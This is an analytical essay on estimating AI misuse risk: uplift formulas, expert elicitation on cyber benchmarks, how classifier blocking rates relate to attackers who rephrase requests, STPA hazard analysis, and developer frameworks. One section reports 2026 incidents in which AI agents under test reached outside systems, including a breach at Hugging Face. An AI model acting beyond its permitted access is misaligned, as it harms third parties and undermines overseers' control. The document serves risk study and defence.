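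### From an ability to a chance of harm

A better laboratory technician doesn't necessarily cause more deaths. To estimate how much an ability adds to the danger, researchers have begun to build models of failure for AI, using the event trees and fault trees of nuclear engineering. Much of this work comes from SaferAI, the organisation behind the marking scheme for developers' frameworks. For misuse, its researchers multiply four quantities:

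Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They estimate each quantity without AI and then with a model of a given ability. The difference, which they call uplift, is the risk the model adds.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this on one stage of a cyberattack in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into a large company's systems, installs malicious software and then steals data or demands a ransom. The researchers asked experts only about the software stage. Professional forecasters had put a group's chance of completing that stage without AI at 25%.

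The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles that records the fastest human team's time on each. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest a model could reliably solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They had fifteen minutes per task to read the description, write down an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise it.

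Overall, the experts thought that the models available at the time would raise the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A's average | Group B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |

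Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought real attacks are messier than puzzles and few criminals know how to use a model well. The groups disagreed about whether the benchmark measures anything that matters in practice, and testing models on more puzzles wouldn't settle that.

Discussion brought people's answers closer together within each group but left the groups far apart, much like the hospital teams that scored the same medicines. By the four-hour task, only five people's answers remained, because two experts had left early and the researchers had excluded two others who misunderstood the question. Three of the five answered 55% or 60% and the other two answered 33%, so the average of 48% matched no one's answer.

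Because the estimates go into the formula, the disagreement can change a regulator's decision. Suppose ten criminal groups each make five attempts a year, with a 20% chance of getting in, a 25% chance of then installing their software and a 40% chance of then achieving their aim. If each success causes $20 million of damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the chance of installing the software to 33%, as Group B estimates, the expected harm rises to about $26 million. With Group A's estimate of 58%, it rises to about $46 million. A regulator that tolerated up to $30 million would approve the model using Group B's estimate but reject it using Group A's.

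One expert suggested checking for effects in the real world. Models could already solve tasks like the easiest one, so the expert would have expected to see some effects if that ability helped criminals substantially. The study didn't check for them.

### A larger model and its missing data

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used two benchmarks and estimated all four quantities, with a range around each figure. It then sampled thousands of combinations of values from those ranges to show how uncertain the total was.

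The work this demands from experts is a practical obstacle. Each expert had to give about 50 estimates for a single scenario, each with a range and a reason. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine provided estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model simulate five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible figures.

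The researchers could compare the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were as much as 70% lower. These three quantities are multiplied together, so halving each one reduces the total to an eighth. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was more than ten times the language model's.

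For seven of the nine scenarios, the results suggest that the AI models of late 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest increase was for phishing, which depends on deceiving people. Neither benchmark measures that skill, so the estimators had to guess a model's ability to deceive from its performance on technical tasks.

In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. The language model's output suggested that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but the researchers also found a statistical cause. Their estimates without AI included a small chance of very high values, which the language model often left out when it estimated the effect of AI. Suppose an attack does $1 million of damage 95% of the time and $50 million the other 5%, for an average of $3.45 million. An estimator who leaves out the $50 million cases will put the average at $1 million, and AI will seem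 to have reduced the damage.

Murray and colleagues say that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to an increase in any of the four quantities, and they advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will let other experts see disagreements that vague wording would hide.

### What researchers have checked against events

Most checks on these models so far compare one set of judgments with another. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account of the method, describes a test in which a cybersecurity expert reviewed twelve probabilities, three of which the researchers had replaced with false figures. The expert objected to all three. This is good evidence that he read the figures carefully and could spot large errors, but it doesn't show that the nine he accepted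 were right.

The researchers also had the language model estimate the same risk from two different benchmarks, and the two answers were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. They acknowledge that this shows reliability but not accuracy. The laboratory trial is a reason to take that distinction seriously, because its forecasters were also experts judging how much AI would help people, and their forecast for the AI group was about five times too high.

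Murray and colleagues plan to test their predictions against outcomes. They want to register the predictions before other researchers run trials of AI assistance in cybersecurity, then compare them with the results. One of their models also predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve nearly all the tasks on a benchmark of real software flaws. Companies that track cyberattacks should be able to see such a rise. If AI reached that level and attacks per group stayed flat, the prediction would look wrong.

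Even then, the cause would be hard to establish, because AI models improve every few months and attackers and defenders change their methods. Attacks might rise because of AI, higher ransom payments or more people joining criminal groups. If they didn't rise, AI might not be helping attackers, or it might be helping defenders just as much. The cyber risk models include almost nothing about how defenders would respond, which probably makes their estimates too high in the long run.

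For biological weapons, the record is nearly empty. The lack of attacks in recent years only loosely limits how common they can be. Ten years without an attack would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk as high as 26%. It would also be weak evidence about the next ten years if AI has made attacks easier in the meantime.

### From a safeguard to a lower risk

None of these studies tests whether a developer's safeguards work. Hong and colleagues gave their participants models with the safety classifiers switched off. The experts in the pilot study assumed that the criminals could use the model freely. The nine cyber scenarios make the same assumption, although Murray and colleagues say they could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. These were sensible choices for measuring what a model can do, but they leave the testing of safeguards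 to the developers.

Those tests usually measure something narrower than risk, such as the share of dangerous requests that a classifier blocks. A classifier that blocks 95% of requests doesn't necessarily stop 95% of attackers. If a group asks for the same thing in 20 different ways and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the group has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer:

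1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A blocking rate can't show whether a safeguard prevents more or less harm than the rate suggests. It may prevent more, because a project may need dozens of answers, and a developer may notice the repeated attempts and close the account. But people may also turn to another company's model after a refusal, in which case the safeguard protects the developer's reputation more than it protects the public.

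A better test would add to a trial like Hong and colleagues' a third group that uses the models as the public gets them, with every safeguard switched on. If the unrestricted models helped people and the public ones didn't, that would be direct evidence that the safeguards remove the help. The trial would need many more participants than the first one had, or tasks that more beginners can finish. Its volunteers would still be following the rules, so they would have less reason than an attacker to keep looking for a way around the safeguards.

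### Dangers that nobody put in the model

A developer can accurately estimate the probability of every listed route to harm and still overlook the most important route because it isn't on the list. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, finds that developers mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying dangers, but describe no systematic method. He proposes one called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use in aviation, railways and car making.

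The method requires no probabilities. Analysts begin with the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each instruction in the diagram, they ask how harm could result if someone failed to give it, gave it when it was dangerous or at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. Finally, they look for reasons each of these might happen.

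The hospital-bed maker could apply this to its order for emergency motors from the second supplier. The purchasing director might not place the order because nobody told her that the first factory had stopped. She might order motors that don't fit the current beds. She might wait until the eight weeks of stock had nearly run out, or cancel the order after the first factory reopened but before it was producing reliably. In each case both suppliers and the warehouse could be working as planned. A risk register with one line for "loss of motor supplier" would probably list none of these problems.

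The method suits AI developers because their safeguards also depend on people and programs passing information to each other. Even if a filter works and a reviewer is competent, the person who can halt a test may get the reviewer's warning too late. Mylius applied the method to a published safety plan and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis might have missed.

The evidence that the method prevents accidents is limited. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That result is impressive for the time spent, but it is a judgment made in hindsight. The method also produces long lists without showing which items are likely, so a developer with a limited budget must still estimate probabilities to choose among them.

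For their quantitative modelling, Murray and colleagues started with about 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and admit that their selection favoured those that had been common in the past. Experts had suggested newer possibilities, including an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) as the attacker. The researchers thought leaving out such scenarios might be justified because they would probably account for little of the risk over the next twelve months.

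### What the incidents of 2026 tested

Within that period, agents under test reached outside systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on such incidents in 2026, including a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These incidents partly test the developers' frameworks, because anyone can compare what happened with what the frameworks had listed.

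OpenAI's 2025 framework did list cyberattacks among the dangers it tracked, but, as with Britain's pandemic entries, listing the danger did not ensure the right preparation. Below the Critical level, the framework required safeguards only by the time of release, which comes after testing. A developer could therefore have identified the right danger and still have scheduled the required safeguards too late for an accident during a test. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework.

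The incidents also bear on how well benchmark scores reflect real ability. In the laboratory trial, a beginner had to understand a model's advice and carry it out by hand. An agent that works on computers can act on its own, so a high score on hacking tasks may predict what it can do better than a high score in biology predicts what a beginner can do with a model's help. Developers shouldn't assume that one benchmark overstates the danger because another did.

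To estimate a probability from these incidents, researchers would need to know how many comparable tests ended without one, how closely the developers were watching and how much damage resulted. The incidents do show that a scenario with little history can occur within a year of researchers setting it aside. The twelve-month judgment may still have been right about the share of total harm, since ordinary criminals may have caused far more.

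### Precaution and revision

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts, concludes that the effectiveness of current safeguards and frameworks is uncertain. This does not mean they are ineffective, and the remedy depends on the source of the uncertainty.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) sort unsolved problems by cause. Some exist because scientists disagree, some because AI developers' practices conflict with established risk management, and some because organisations haven't done what everyone agrees they should. The question of whether a benchmark score predicts harm seems to belong with the scientific disagreements, and another rule wouldn't resolve it. By contrast, Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.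 Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, but developers could start such a list without a scientific breakthrough.

They also caution that a short list of problems in an area may mean that few people have studied it. Similarly, a category with no known weaknesses in a developer's framework may be one that nobody has tested.

Developers can reply that they set thresholds as a precaution and revise them as evidence comes in. They can't wait for a catastrophe to prove that a model is dangerous, and an imprecise trial result is no reason to remove a safeguard. If a model might make a deadly attack two and a half times as likely to succeed, a developer may reasonably act on that possibility even though the best estimate of the increase is much lower.

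Precaution is a good answer to anyone who demands proof of harm before a developer acts, but developers still need estimates. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would prevent an attack that does $10 billion of damage. If it lowers the yearly chance of the attack by one percentage point, it saves an expected $100 million and is worth the money. If it lowers the chance by a tenth of a point, it saves an expected $10 million, and the developer might protect more people by spending the money on something else. Precaution can justify acting on a rough estimate of how much the safeguard lowers the risk, but not ignoring a tenfold difference in that estimate.

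Revising a framework is also a strength only if it responds to evidence. A developer might raise a threshold because a trial was reassuring or because a competitor released a stronger model, and in both cases it would publish a new version of its framework. Outsiders could tell which reason applied if developers said beforehand which results would make them tighten or relax a threshold. For the weapons threshold, a developer might commit to keeping its safeguards unless a trial showed that current models raise beginners' success by less than half, with a margin of error narrow enough to exclude a doubling. Hong and colleagues' result wouldn't meet that standard, because its range extends to 2.62, which is more than a doubling.
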